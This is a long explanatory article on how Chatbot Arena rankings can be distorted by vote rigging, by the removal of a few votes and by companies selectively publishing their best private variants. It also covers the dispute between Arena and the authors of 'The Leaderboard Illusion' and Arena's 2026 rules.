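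*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can also promote a target model by rigging battles in which it doesn't appear. The Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, so an undeserved loss to a third model still lowers a rival's score. In the paper's simulations, 20,000 dishonest votes raised the target by about four places on average when the attacker rigged only the target's own battles, and by about ten when the attacker rigged every battle.

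Those figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. In a test with a target ranked 92nd, Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in half of the battles. Four strategies rigged only the target's battles and differed in how the attacker voted in other battles. Two of these no longer raised the target's rank, while the other two still raised it by two and three places. The two strategies that rigged every battle raised it by four and six places. Better blinding would therefore weaken a campaign, but hiding half of the identities would not stop it.

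A gain of six places from 92nd may reflect only a small change in score, since models in the middle of a long leaderboard can be only a few points apart. Min and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic simulation with 25 models, in which the attacker had to rely on a trained classifier. Strategies that rigged every battle gained three to five places on average. Correcting the leaderboard for answer length did little to reduce these gains.

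The Google-led study includes a statement from Chatbot Arena that, as of January 2025, it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only modestly reassuring, because Min and colleagues found that one of their strategies was hard to distinguish from normal voting, so a successful campaign of that kind might have gone unnoticed.

### What the defences cost

Both research groups looked for ways to make rigging harder. Most of the defences also cost honest voters or readers something:

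| Defence | Effect on a campaign | Cost to everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login tied to an email address, phone number or social media account | Each fake voter needs a separate identity | People may ask different questions when they aren't anonymous |
| A limit on votes per account | The campaign needs more accounts | Frequent honest voters lose votes |
| A test for bots before each vote | Each vote costs more | Voting becomes slower |
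| Counting repeated prompts less or not at all | The attacker must keep preparing new prompts | Votes on common questions count for less |
| Publishing slightly altered scores | Attackers who copy the public ranking stand out | Readers see a less accurate ranking |
| Discarding unlikely results | Many dishonest votes disappear | Honest upsets disappear too |

Chatbot Arena had bot protection, rate limits and a check for malicious users before the Google-led study, and was adding logins and another bot test when the study came out.

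Penalising repeated prompts looks in theory like the strongest of these defences, but it adds this expense only for attackers whose classifiers work on a single prompt. At the Google-led team's price of $2.20 per prompt, taking claude-3-5-sonnet from fifth to first would cost such an attacker about $453,000 for 206,000 prompts if none could be reused, compared with $440 for reusing the same 200. Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it had not seen in training, and a company can recognise its own model's answers from its server logs for almost nothing.

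Checking how people vote is easier, but attackers can adapt. The Google-led team compared each user's votes with those of typical users. This check caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but missed those who voted in line with the public ranking. If the site adds random noise to its published scores, the votes of attackers who follow those scores start to differ from the votes of honest users, who judge the answers themselves. More noise makes these attackers easier to catch but also makes the leaderboard less useful.

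Min and colleagues tested two simpler rules. Suspending users who cast the same vote 100 times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from one crude strategy, but an attacker can avoid suspension by varying the votes. The other rule discards votes against a model that the existing scores strongly favour. With the cut-off at a 90% expected win rate, the strategies that rigged every battle still gained nine or ten places. Lowering it to 70% only reduced the gain to six or seven.

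The 70% rule would seriously distort honest results. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, the rule would discard every honest vote for the weaker model. The stronger model would be left with a perfect record, and the gap between them would look much larger than it is.

The Google-led team acknowledged that no defence can exclude a wealthy attacker, who could hire many people to cast mostly legitimate votes. Independent fans are even harder to catch, because someone who votes honestly in 19 battles out of 20 and supports a favourite in the other one looks almost exactly like everyone else.

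### How two votes changed first place

When the leading models are nearly tied, a handful of votes can decide which one comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed two votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes and recalculated the scores. Two preview versions of GPT-4 swapped first and second place.

Checking every possible pair of votes would mean recalculating the ranking about 1.65 billion times, so the researchers used a shortcut called an influence score. This estimates how much the gap between two models would change if one vote disappeared. To a first approximation, a vote's pull on a model's strength is proportional to

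$$y - p$$

where *y* is 1 if the model won and 0 if it lost, and *p* is the chance of winning that the fitted scores gave it. A loss in an even battle has a pull of −0.5. A loss that the model had a 90% chance of avoiding has a pull of −0.9, so removing it helps the model almost twice as much. The pull of any single vote also shrinks as the model's total number of battles grows.

The method starts with the pairs of models that have the closest scores. It sorts the votes by their estimated effect on the gap between them, removes the most influential ones and refits the ranking to check whether the order changes. Every reported change is therefore real, but the method can miss others because some votes have little effect individually and a large effect together. With about 50,000 votes, the process takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

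The two votes the study found were both upsets. The second-placed version of GPT-4 had lost to two models far down the ranking, Vicuna-13b on a question about Python packages and Stripedhyena-nous-7b on a request for C++ project ideas. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it predicted that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's answer both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention. They may also have preferred a shorter answer, or recognised GPT-4 and voted against it, but the votes alone don't show which explanation is right.

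The result reflects how close the two models were more than how easily votes can move a score. Suppose a model has 5,000 battles with a typical mix of strong and weak opponents. Removing two losses that it had a 90% chance of avoiding would raise its score by only about 0.3 points. A change that small can put a model in first place only if it was already practically tied for first.

Huang, Shen and colleagues tested the role of close scores by excluding the leader's nearest rivals. Without the battles involving the second-placed model, it took 38 removals to unseat the leader. Without the models in second to fifth place, it took 63.

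They also chose which votes to remove for maximum effect. When they instead removed a random 1% of votes, or about 575, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. With a random 0.1%, it did so 97% of the time. Ordinary gaps in the data are therefore much less dangerous than targeted removal, although losing first place in 23 of 100 trials is still a lot for a model ranked as the best.

MT-bench, an older comparison with 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Changing its top model from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its demanding questions and expert judges, mostly graduate students, separated the models more clearly.

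That is plausible, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast. Each model takes part in a third of the battles on average in MT-bench, which has only six models, but in about 3% in the Chatbot Arena data, which has 64. A vote between two minor models has little influence on which model ranks first but still counts in the total, which lowers the arena's percentage. The number of removals needed in the arena once the closest rivals were gone, 63, is not so far from MT-bench's 92.

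The same weakness appears in professional basketball, which has no anonymous voters. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team in the researchers' Bradley-Terry ranking. The researchers also found no clear difference between human and AI judges.

### Adding and reversing votes

Someone who wants to change a ranking is more likely to add votes than to remove them. In May 2026, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to votes that someone adds or reverses. These are the smallest changes they found that replaced the top model, with a limit of 5% of all votes:

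| Votes | Removed | Reversed | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench | 92 | 46 | None found |

Reversing a vote has more effect than removing it, because the original winner loses a win and also gains a loss. In the most restricted version of the test, the researchers chose only which two models would meet, and the model with the higher score always won. Adding nine such battles was enough to change first place. When two models are this close, the choice of which pairs meet can therefore change the leader even if every vote is honest.

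The numbers of removals are upper limits on how many are needed. On the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five removals and Huang, Shen and colleagues needed two. For WebDev Arena, which compares models that build websites, the two studies found 179 and 18. The newer method picks votes by their estimated influence without recalculating the ranking after each choice, and the researchers warn that these estimates are less accurate for larger changes. The method is therefore better at showing that a ranking is fragile than at measuring how fragile.

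In the same study, removing the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. Retiring a popular model could therefore change the ranking much more than a few stray votes would.

Confidence intervals offer some protection against stray votes. When Huang, Shen and colleagues tested interval-based ranks, changing which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena took the removal of 29 votes instead of two. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models to overtake the other by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 12 reversed votes instead of one.

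Loyal voters could still easily exceed those numbers. If fans decide 5% of a model's 20,000 battles, they cast 1,000 votes. In an otherwise even record, about 500 of those would have gone the other way. Fans don't pick the most influential battles as the researchers did, so each of their votes has less effect. But 500 changed results would still add the 17 points calculated above, and the confidence interval for a model with 20,000 votes is only a few points on either side.

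## How choosing the best of several variants raises a score

A model's score can be too high even if every vote is honest and no voter recognises a model. One cause is selective submission, in which a company tests several private variants (unreleased versions under code names) and publishes only the best score. Some of the winner's lead may be real, because voters like some versions more than others. The rest is luck and would vanish if new voters judged the same model. Statisticians call this effect selection bias.

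Arena's critics have put the gain from selective submission as high as 100 points, while Arena has put it at about 11. Most of the disagreement is over whether to count the part of the gain that comes from the chosen variant actually being better than the others.

### How much luck one score contains

Take a model that is exactly as good as its opponents, and suppose the opponents' own scores are already well measured. Each vote is then like a coin toss. After 1,000 votes the model will have won about 500, give or take 16. (The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of the number of heads in *n* tosses is half the square root of *n*.) Sixteen votes are 1.6% of 1,000. Near an even record, each percentage point of wins is worth about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the typical error in the score is about 11 points. For any number of votes, this noise *s* is

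$$s \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

At 3,000 votes it is about 6 points.

The noise is larger if the opponents are much weaker or stronger than the model, because a predictable vote carries less information. For a model that wins 90% of its battles, the 347 becomes 579.

### Picking the highest of several equal scores

If the company enters the same model twice under different code names and each copy gets 1,000 votes, the two scores will differ by about 12 points on average. Their midpoint is correct on average, and the higher score is half the difference above it. The company therefore gains an average of about 6 points, or 0.56 times the noise, by publishing the higher score.

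More copies mean more chances of a lucky score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of *N* equal variants exceeds their true score by an average of

$$c_N \times s$$

where *c*ₙ is a known constant for each number of variants:

| Equal variants tested | Constant | Gain at 1,000 votes each | Gain at 3,000 votes each | Chance that the winner's 95% interval contains its true score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
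| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 95% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points | 78% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 points | 12 points | 60% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points | 28% |

The gain in score grows slowly with the number of variants, and going from 10 to 50 increases it by less than half. Selection affects the confidence interval much more than the score. An ordinary 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true score. With ten variants, the winner's interval avoids this only if all ten intervals do, which has a probability of 0.975^10, or about 78%.

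Benchmarks with fixed questions have the same weakness. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two systems with identical true performance, one of which tries more variants. Reporting its best variant's score on the same questions used to choose that variant inflated the system's score by 1.5 percentage points with 3 variants and 4.0 points with 50. The second figure is 2.7 times the first, which matches the ratio of the exact constants for 3 and 50 variants.

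Even if every company enters only one model, the leader's score is probably a little too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this rank-induced bias. Among models with the same average performance, those near the top tend to have had good luck and those near the bottom bad luck. Selective submission adds to this bias, but only for companies that test several variants.

### What a few lucky points do to a rank

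A gain of six or ten points matters because the leading models are close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the model in first place on Arena had a 58% win rate against the model in twentieth. That corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or an average of 3 points per place, so a model that gained ten points by luck could move up three places.

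Hays and colleagues also simulated how entering extra copies of a model affects its rank. They took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, generated artificial votes from them, and recorded the rank of a model's best copy after adding between one and five extra copies. Some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had at most about 30 votes.

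An extra copy also becomes an opponent for every other model, and it changes the fitted scores by taking wins from its rivals if it is strong or giving them wins if it is weak. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small as votes accumulate. With enough votes and enough models, a company therefore gains from copying any model that has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first.

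If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one company enters ten copies instead, it has 10 of the 19 entries and a 53% chance.

The simulation used public copies rather than private variants, and it ranked models without allowing ties. Many of the models that changed places would count as tied under Arena's rank spreads. But a company that announces a first place usually benefits from the raw rank, regardless of the spread.

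### Separating real differences from luck

Companies rarely have a reason to test identical copies. Their variants may differ in training data, tone or how long they think before answering, so voters really do prefer some to others. Let *t* be the spread of the variants' true scores, measured as a standard deviation like the noise *s*. Real differences and noise are independent, so their squares add up, and the best observed score exceeds the average variant's true score by

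$$c_N\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$$

If both follow bell curves, this gain splits in proportion to the squares:

$$\text{real part}=c_N\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}} \qquad \text{lucky part}=c_N\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}$$

Suppose a company tests ten variants with a real spread of 30 points and gives each 1,000 votes, which leaves 11 points of noise. The total spread of the scores is the square root of 30² + 11², or about 32 points. The best of ten variants is expected to score 1.54 times this spread above the average, a gain of 49 points. Real differences make up 88% of the variance (900 of 1,021), so about 43 points of the gain are real on this arena and about 6 are luck.

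The result depends heavily on the real spread. With ten variants and 11 points of noise, the gain divides as follows:

| Real spread | Total gain | Real part | Lucky part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 10 points | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| 20 points | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| 30 points | 49 | 43 | 6 |

The part of the gain that comes from luck shrinks as the variants differ more in quality. A variant that is much better than the others usually wins whether or not it was lucky, but luck determines the winner when all are about equal. A company that tests a wide range of variants will gain more points in total than one that tests near-copies, but fewer of those points will come from luck.

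### How fresh votes remove the luck

The winner was chosen because of its original votes, so only those votes carry the lucky part. New votes on the same model are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. If *μ* is the chosen variant's true score, *L* is its luck in the first *n* votes, and *m* fresh votes arrive, the combined score is on average about

$$\frac{n(\mu+L)+m\mu}{n+m}=\mu+\frac{n}{n+m}L$$

In the example where luck accounts for 6 points after 1,000 votes, adding 1,000 votes reduces the luck to 3 points, and adding 9,000 instead reduces it to 0.6. The 43 real points do not shrink with more votes. The formula assumes that the new voters and prompts resemble the old ones and that the company releases the same model it tested.

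Arena is therefore right that selection bias goes to zero as fresh votes accumulate, but whether this happens "quickly" depends on the model's traffic. A model with 3,000 votes from private testing needs 3,000 fresh votes to halve the bias and 27,000 to remove nine-tenths of it. In its reply to the critics, Arena planned to call some scores "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. With 3,000 private votes, 60% of the bias would remain when Arena removed the label, which is between 8 and 9 points for the best of 50 equally good variants.

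Arena could remove the luck by leaving private votes out of the public score. Hays and colleagues point out that companies would then gain nothing from noise in private testing but would still learn which variant voters prefer. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* applies a similar idea to fixed questions. Its method repeatedly splits the questions, choosing a version on some and scoring it on the others, and the resulting estimate has almost no bias.

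Discarding the private votes can make one model's score less accurate at first. Suppose the best of ten equally strong variants has 3,000 private votes and 1,000 fresh ones. Its combined score is about 7 points too high on average, and its typical error, counting both bias and noise, is about 8 points. A score from the fresh votes alone is correct on average, but its typical error is 11 points. However, the error in the combined score favours the company that ran ten tests, whereas the error from fresh votes alone is equally likely to go either way.

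Another solution, proposed by Hays and colleagues and called You-Rank-We-Rank, has each company rank its own models before it knows their scores. The site then lowers scores where necessary so that no model finishes above one its company ranked higher. If a company enters two identical copies of a model and ranks copy A higher, copy B can't finish above copy A. The company's best score is therefore copy A's score, just as if it had entered only that copy.

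This works less well when a company doesn't know which of its models is better. If it puts a weak model first, that model lowers the scores of all the others. Hays and colleagues suggest that companies could learn the order from private tests, or that the site could ignore their ranking wherever the votes already separate two models clearly.

### What the critics and Arena each calculated

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average true score of 1,200. They generated battles, fitted Bradley-Terry scores and recorded the highest score among up to 50 variants. The May 2025 version reports the gain from choosing the highest score inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary of findings and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and an appendix.

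A gain of 100 points from 10 variants and a gain of 50 from 20 cannot both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants never lowers the expected best score. The first gain requires a total spread of 65 points, and the second requires 27. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, so the 50-point figure is safer to quote. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, discusses a plot with a 100-point gain for 20 variants, and the abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives no figure for the gain.

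If each variant had 3,000 votes, about 3 of those 50 points would come from luck and the other 47 from real differences between the variants.

Arena fairly objected that the critics had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the size of the gain depended entirely on it. In the critics' live experiment, two different versions of one Cohere model finished 38 points apart, but one pair is weak evidence of the typical spread. Arena has the scores of every private variant, so it could publish the actual spreads without naming any company.

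Arena also complained that the original plot drew numbers from bell curves instead of fitting Bradley-Terry scores. This matters less, because with thousands of votes the errors in Bradley-Terry scores roughly follow a bell curve anyway, and the May version describes simulated battles.

For its own estimate, Arena simulated many identical submissions, using real data from the platform as the starting point. It found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Since the submissions were identical, all of this is luck. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes the same case and arrives at 17.7 points, which makes it possible to compare the two sides directly. The table shows their results for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, next to the results from the constants above:

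| Calculation | Published gain | Gain with the exact constant | Lucky part of that gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena, identical variants | about 11 | 14 | 14 |
| *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identical variants | 17.7 | 14 | 14 |
| *The Leaderboard Illusion*, real spread of 20 points | about 56 | 47 | 4 |

The appendix's estimate is too high because it replaces the constant with √(2 ln *N*), a common approximation that is too high for small numbers of variants. For 50 variants, it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25. Arena's lower figure may be due to ties. If a third of votes are ties and each counts as half a win for both models, the noise falls by about 18% and the expected gain drops from 14 points to 12.

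For identical variants, the two sides differ by only about 7 points. Their larger dispute is over how much of the 56-point gain in the last row is bias. The appendix counts all of it and notes that it never disappears, however many votes are collected. This is true if bias means the difference between the published score and an average variant's score. Arena measures the difference between the published score and the chosen variant's true score, which makes only about 4 points bias.

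Arena's definition is better for someone choosing a model, because they will use the chosen variant, not the average one. But Arena understates the effect by calling it negligible. Eleven points equal nearly four places at the top of the leaderboard, based on the average gap between the first twenty models.

Luck can also raise a private variant's score by much more than either side's main example suggests if the variant has fewer votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates gains of 32 to 56 points for the best of 27 variants, depending on how the evaluation is set up. The estimates use a sample of only 4,676 matches, so each model's score is very noisy. The same study puts the median number of votes at launch at 3,464, for which the formula for equal variants gives a gain of about 12 points.

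### Why a real gain can still mislead

Arena argues that real gains from choosing the best variant are not a problem, since part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. This is a good argument for a company choosing what to release, but it is weaker when readers use the leaderboard to compare companies that had different opportunities to choose among several variants.

Suppose company A's variants have an average true score of 1,200 and company B's average 1,230, and the true scores in each group have a spread of 30 points. A tests ten variants on the arena with 1,000 votes each and publishes the one with the highest score. B may enter only one and can't otherwise tell which of its variants voters will prefer. On average, A's published model starts at 1,249, partly through luck, and settles at 1,243 after new votes. B's model scores 1,230. Voters do prefer A's published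 model, so the ranking is correct. But if B had also tested ten variants, its published model would have settled at about 1,273 and led by 30 points.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar simulation, in which a weaker family of models with many private tests overtook a stronger one with a single entry. They assumed that the company with the single entry chose it without guidance. But a company can test its variants on its own users or pay people to compare them, and doing this well would recover some of the gain it misses by not testing privately on the arena. Testing on the arena still has an advantage, because the votes come from the same voters and prompts that will determine the ranking.

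The 43 real points measure how much more arena voters like the chosen variant's answers to arena prompts, so they may not carry over in full to other tasks. Suppose a hospital wants a model for summarising patient notes, and the ten variants differ by the same 30 points in how well they do that. The hospital gains the full 43 points if arena performance and summarising performance are perfectly correlated, about 13 if the correlation is 0.3, and none if there is no correlation.

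The correlation can also be negative. If the variants voters like best tend to leave out awkward details, choosing by votes will on average pick a variant that leaves out more of them. Testing more variants would then make the chosen model worse for the hospital while raising its arena score.

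## Private testing on Arena: the evidence, the dispute and the current rules

Companies test several private variants on Arena before they release a model. The best evidence of how many comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study critical of Arena that appeared in April 2025. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose language models compete on Arena.

The study grew out of a complaint by the Cohere researchers, who submitted a model named Aya Expanse in 2024 and noticed that it took part in fewer battles than proprietary models did. When they asked Arena about this in November, they learned that some companies were testing several variants privately, and they started counting them.

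### How the researchers traced private variants

The study draws on four collections of data:

| Data | Size | Period | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battle records from Arena | about 2 million battles | April 2023 to January 2025 | How prompts changed over time |
| Saved copies of the leaderboard | 14,300 entries on 243 models | January 2024 to April 2025 | Vote counts and retired models |
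| Prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models | 197,217 single-question conversations | November 2024 to April 2025 | Repeated prompts |
| Battles collected by a crawler | 5,864 battles | January to March 2025 | Private variants and how often each model appeared |

The researchers could find private variants only with their crawler, a program that uses a website as a visitor would, because Arena leaves these variants' battles out of the records it releases. The crawler started a battle and asked both models "Who are you?", sometimes telling them to give only their name and who had trained them. It then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. After the vote, the site revealed the models' code names, and the researchers matched each one to what the model had said about itself. For example, "kronus" identified itself as Meta's Llama 73 times. These votes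 should not have affected the ranking, since Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity.

The crawler collected about 150 battles a day, so its 5,864 battles represent about 39 days of collection in a 90-day quarter. A single day of collection had a 78% chance of including a variant that appeared in 1% of battles, and a week of daily collection would almost certainly have included it. However, the crawler could easily have missed a variant that appeared only between collection days.

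The researchers also crawled about 500 battles on the vision leaderboard, which ranks models on questions about images. They found these private variants:

| Company | Main leaderboard | Additional variants on the vision leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun | 1 each | 0 |
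| Not traced to a company | 14 | 0 |

The study's text gives 64 traced variants from ten companies, but its list of code names contains 75 from the same companies. The list is the better evidence because it comes with sample answers that companies can check against their own records. The list also contains six experimental models from LMArena.

Those six show how self-identification can go wrong. They said they were from OpenAI or Google, and the researchers recognised them as LMArena's only by their code names. A model that someone else builds on Meta's downloadable Llama models may also call itself Llama. Some attributions rest on very few answers, too. Seven of Meta's 27 variants, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", identified themselves only 18 times in total. Without them, Meta would still have 20 variants, twice as many as Google. In its published reply to the study, Arena disputed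 many of the claims but not the count for Meta.

The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain developers knew about private testing. The first finding is less certain because any of the 14 untraced variants could have come from an academic laboratory.

### What the count leaves open

The researchers never saw the private scores, so they couldn't check whether Meta published the variant that scored highest. It is also unclear how many of the 27 variants were candidates for the same place on the leaderboard, since a company may test a large model and a small one at the same time and intend to release both. The part of a published score that is due to luck depends on how many variants the company chose between, which could be well below 27.

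The study also dates all 27 to March 2025, but its own sampling figures show that two of them, "frost" and "anonymous-engine-2", were already in battles in February.

For earlier periods, the researchers have only circumstantial evidence. Google took first place with a version of Gemini on 14 November 2024, OpenAI replaced it on 20 November, and Google regained first place the next day with another version. The researchers think a company is unlikely to manage this unless it tests several variants in parallel. That is plausible, but Google could also have finished two updates a week apart, so this evidence is much weaker than the code names.

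### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025 the researchers tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can answer questions about images, without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which Cohere had judged equally serious candidates for release based on internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

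The confidence intervals in the revised study make it possible to test both gaps. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. The two identical copies have intervals of about ±21 and ±21.5 points, so their standard errors are 10.7 and 11.0. The gap between the scores, measured in its own standard errors, is

$$\frac{1069-1052}{\sqrt{10.7^2+11.0^2}}\approx\frac{17}{15.3}\approx 1.1$$

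Two identical models would finish at least this far apart about 27% of the time, so the gap is ordinary noise. For the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, with intervals of about ±27 and ±20.5, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{1097-1059}{\sqrt{13.8^2+10.5^2}}\approx\frac{38}{17.3}\approx 2.2$$

Equally good models would finish this far apart only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version, although the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 72 points. The researchers call the two scores "extreme ends", so they may have chosen the pair for its wide gap. Among three equally good variants, for instance, the widest gap would be this large about 7% of the time by chance.

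Arena objected that the first pair's intervals overlap and that the original study had left the intervals out, although Arena had supplied them. (Arena's own figures for the pair, 1,069 and 1,054, are slightly closer together.) Arena is right that the gap is no evidence of a difference in quality, and the researchers had said so too, since they knew the copies were identical. They were arguing that a company could publish 1,069 and withhold 1,052, which it could do even when the intervals overlap.

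Checking whether intervals overlap is also a poor way to tell whether two models differ. The second pair's intervals overlap too, as they would for any gap below 47 points, but a gap of 34 points is enough to show a difference in a proper 95% test.

The experiment shows on a small scale why companies value private testing. Cohere's own tests had not clearly separated the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, but around a thousand votes on each gave the company a reason to prefer one.

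### What Arena answered

Arena responded on social media and in a longer post. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) quotes the social media response, in which Arena pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. This rule stops a company from advertising the score of a model that nobody can use, but the company can still wait for the private scores and release the variant with the highest one. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found this point the most interesting in the study and was disappointed that Arena had skipped it.

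Arena argues in its longer post that new votes soon remove the effect of luck, and that any lasting gain comes from a better model. Companies that test more variants are still more likely to get that gain.

Arena also rejected the claim that it had an "unstated policy", pointing out that it had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024. But in the post rejecting the claim, it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every company may test multiple variants. A company reading the rules in early 2025 could therefore have learned that private testing was possible without realising that it could enter ten variants at once. Cohere, which had been submitting models since March 2024, found out in conversation that this was allowed.

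Arena answered the charge of favouritism by saying that any company may submit as many variants as it likes while there is capacity, and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more. The audit partly supports this, since small companies such as Reka and StepFun also had private variants, and Arena accepted Cohere's once Cohere submitted them. But the policy is of little use to a developer that doesn't know about it, or to a university group that trains one model a year and so has no variants to choose from.

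Arena added that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This comparison leaves out Meta and Google, for which the audit found 43 and 10. According to the study, Cohere had never tested privately before that period, and its four variants on the main leaderboard were part of the research. Arena's comparison implies that OpenAI and xAI had tested three to five models each. The crawler found three from OpenAI and one from xAI, so it may have missed some, or xAI may have tested more after March.

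One disagreement was about what counts as an open model. Arena complained that the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. In the revised study, fully open-source models account for 8.9% of the data and open-weight models for another 29.7%. Anyone can download open-weight models, but their licences are often more restrictive. Together the two groups make up 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

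### What each side stood to gain

Cohere would benefit if Arena limited private tests by Cohere's larger rivals or showed Cohere's models to more voters. The study acknowledges that some of its authors had submitted models to Arena and that their frustration with the process led to the research. Five authors did not work at Cohere, but one of them worked at the Allen Institute for AI, whose models are also on the leaderboard.

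Arena's paying customers include AI developers it ranks, so it has a commercial reason not to embarrass them by publishing their failed variants. Private testing also makes the site more attractive to visitors, who, as Willison notes, enjoy trying models before anyone else.

Because of these interests, claims that outsiders can check deserve more weight. Companies can check the list of code names, and anyone can read Arena's rules. Only Arena and the companies know the private scores, so Arena's assurance that the effects are minimal is harder to verify.

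### How the critics revised their case

The researchers answered many of Arena's objections by changing the study. The version of 12 May 2025 includes the confidence intervals that Arena had noted were missing and uses simulated battles to estimate the gain from private testing. The researchers kept their claim about an unstated policy and all five of their recommendations.

The study later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference abstract no longer names any company, and refers instead to "one provider" that tested 27 private variants before making public one model, which ranked second. That provider was Meta, which then released a different version from the one Arena had ranked. But Singh, Nan and colleagues' conference slides still showed the number of private variants per company and the Aya experiment, under the heading "Private testing & handpicking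 scores".

### How private testing works under the 2026 rules

Under Arena's rules, last updated on 30 April 2026, a company that has trained ten variants of a new model may test them all at once if Arena has the capacity. Each variant receives its own code name and stays on the site until it has enough votes for a stable score (at least 1,000) or the company withdraws it. Arena sends the results to the company privately and removes the variants.

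The company can then release the variant with the highest score. Arena lists that score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. The rules do not require Arena or the company to publish the other nine scores, or to disclose that those variants existed.

The rules are much stricter after a release. Once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, it will not pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard. A company could get an embarrassing score removed by withdrawing the model early, but it would have to shut down a product it had just launched.

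A company may also offer a model openly on Arena shortly before its general release. It must then publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it has tested the released version. This addresses what went wrong with Meta's model, although Arena doesn't explain in its rules how it would discover a difference. Arena also requires the written confirmation only for these early releases, not for ordinary tests under a code name.

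Arena made three promises in its 2025 reply, and the current rules fulfil all of them in some form:

| Subject | Before the dispute | Promise in 2025 | Rules of April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing several variants | Allowed but not stated explicitly | State that every company may do it | Every company may, within Arena's capacity |
| Label for privately tested models | None | "Provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes, if the company tested more than 10 variants in parallel | "Preliminary" until enough fresh votes, however many variants the company tested |
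| Retired models | Incomplete list | Mark them clearly | Public list |

The label now covers more models than Arena had promised, since it also applies to models from companies with only two variants. But Arena has replaced the figure of 2,000 votes with "enough", so readers can no longer calculate how much of the luck from private testing might remain when the label disappears.

Arena has also lowered the number of votes a privately tested model needs before it is listed. Before the dispute, the minimum was 2,000, counted from the start of testing. It is now 1,000, although Arena says that it typically waits for more. A score based on 1,000 votes is about 40% noisier than one based on 2,000, so a variant is more likely to win by luck.

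### Which recommendations Arena adopted

The researchers shared five recommendations with Arena before they published the study. Cohere repeats them in a shorter form on its website. This is how they compare with Arena's rules:

| Recommendation | Rules of April 2026 | Adopted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no retraction | Arena publishes scores of released models and keeps private results private | Only for released models |
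| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit | No |
| Retire proprietary, open-weight and open-source models at equal rates | No equal rates | No |
| Choose pairs so that each vote reduces uncertainty most | Usually equal chances for public models, with extra battles for new and leading ones | Partly |
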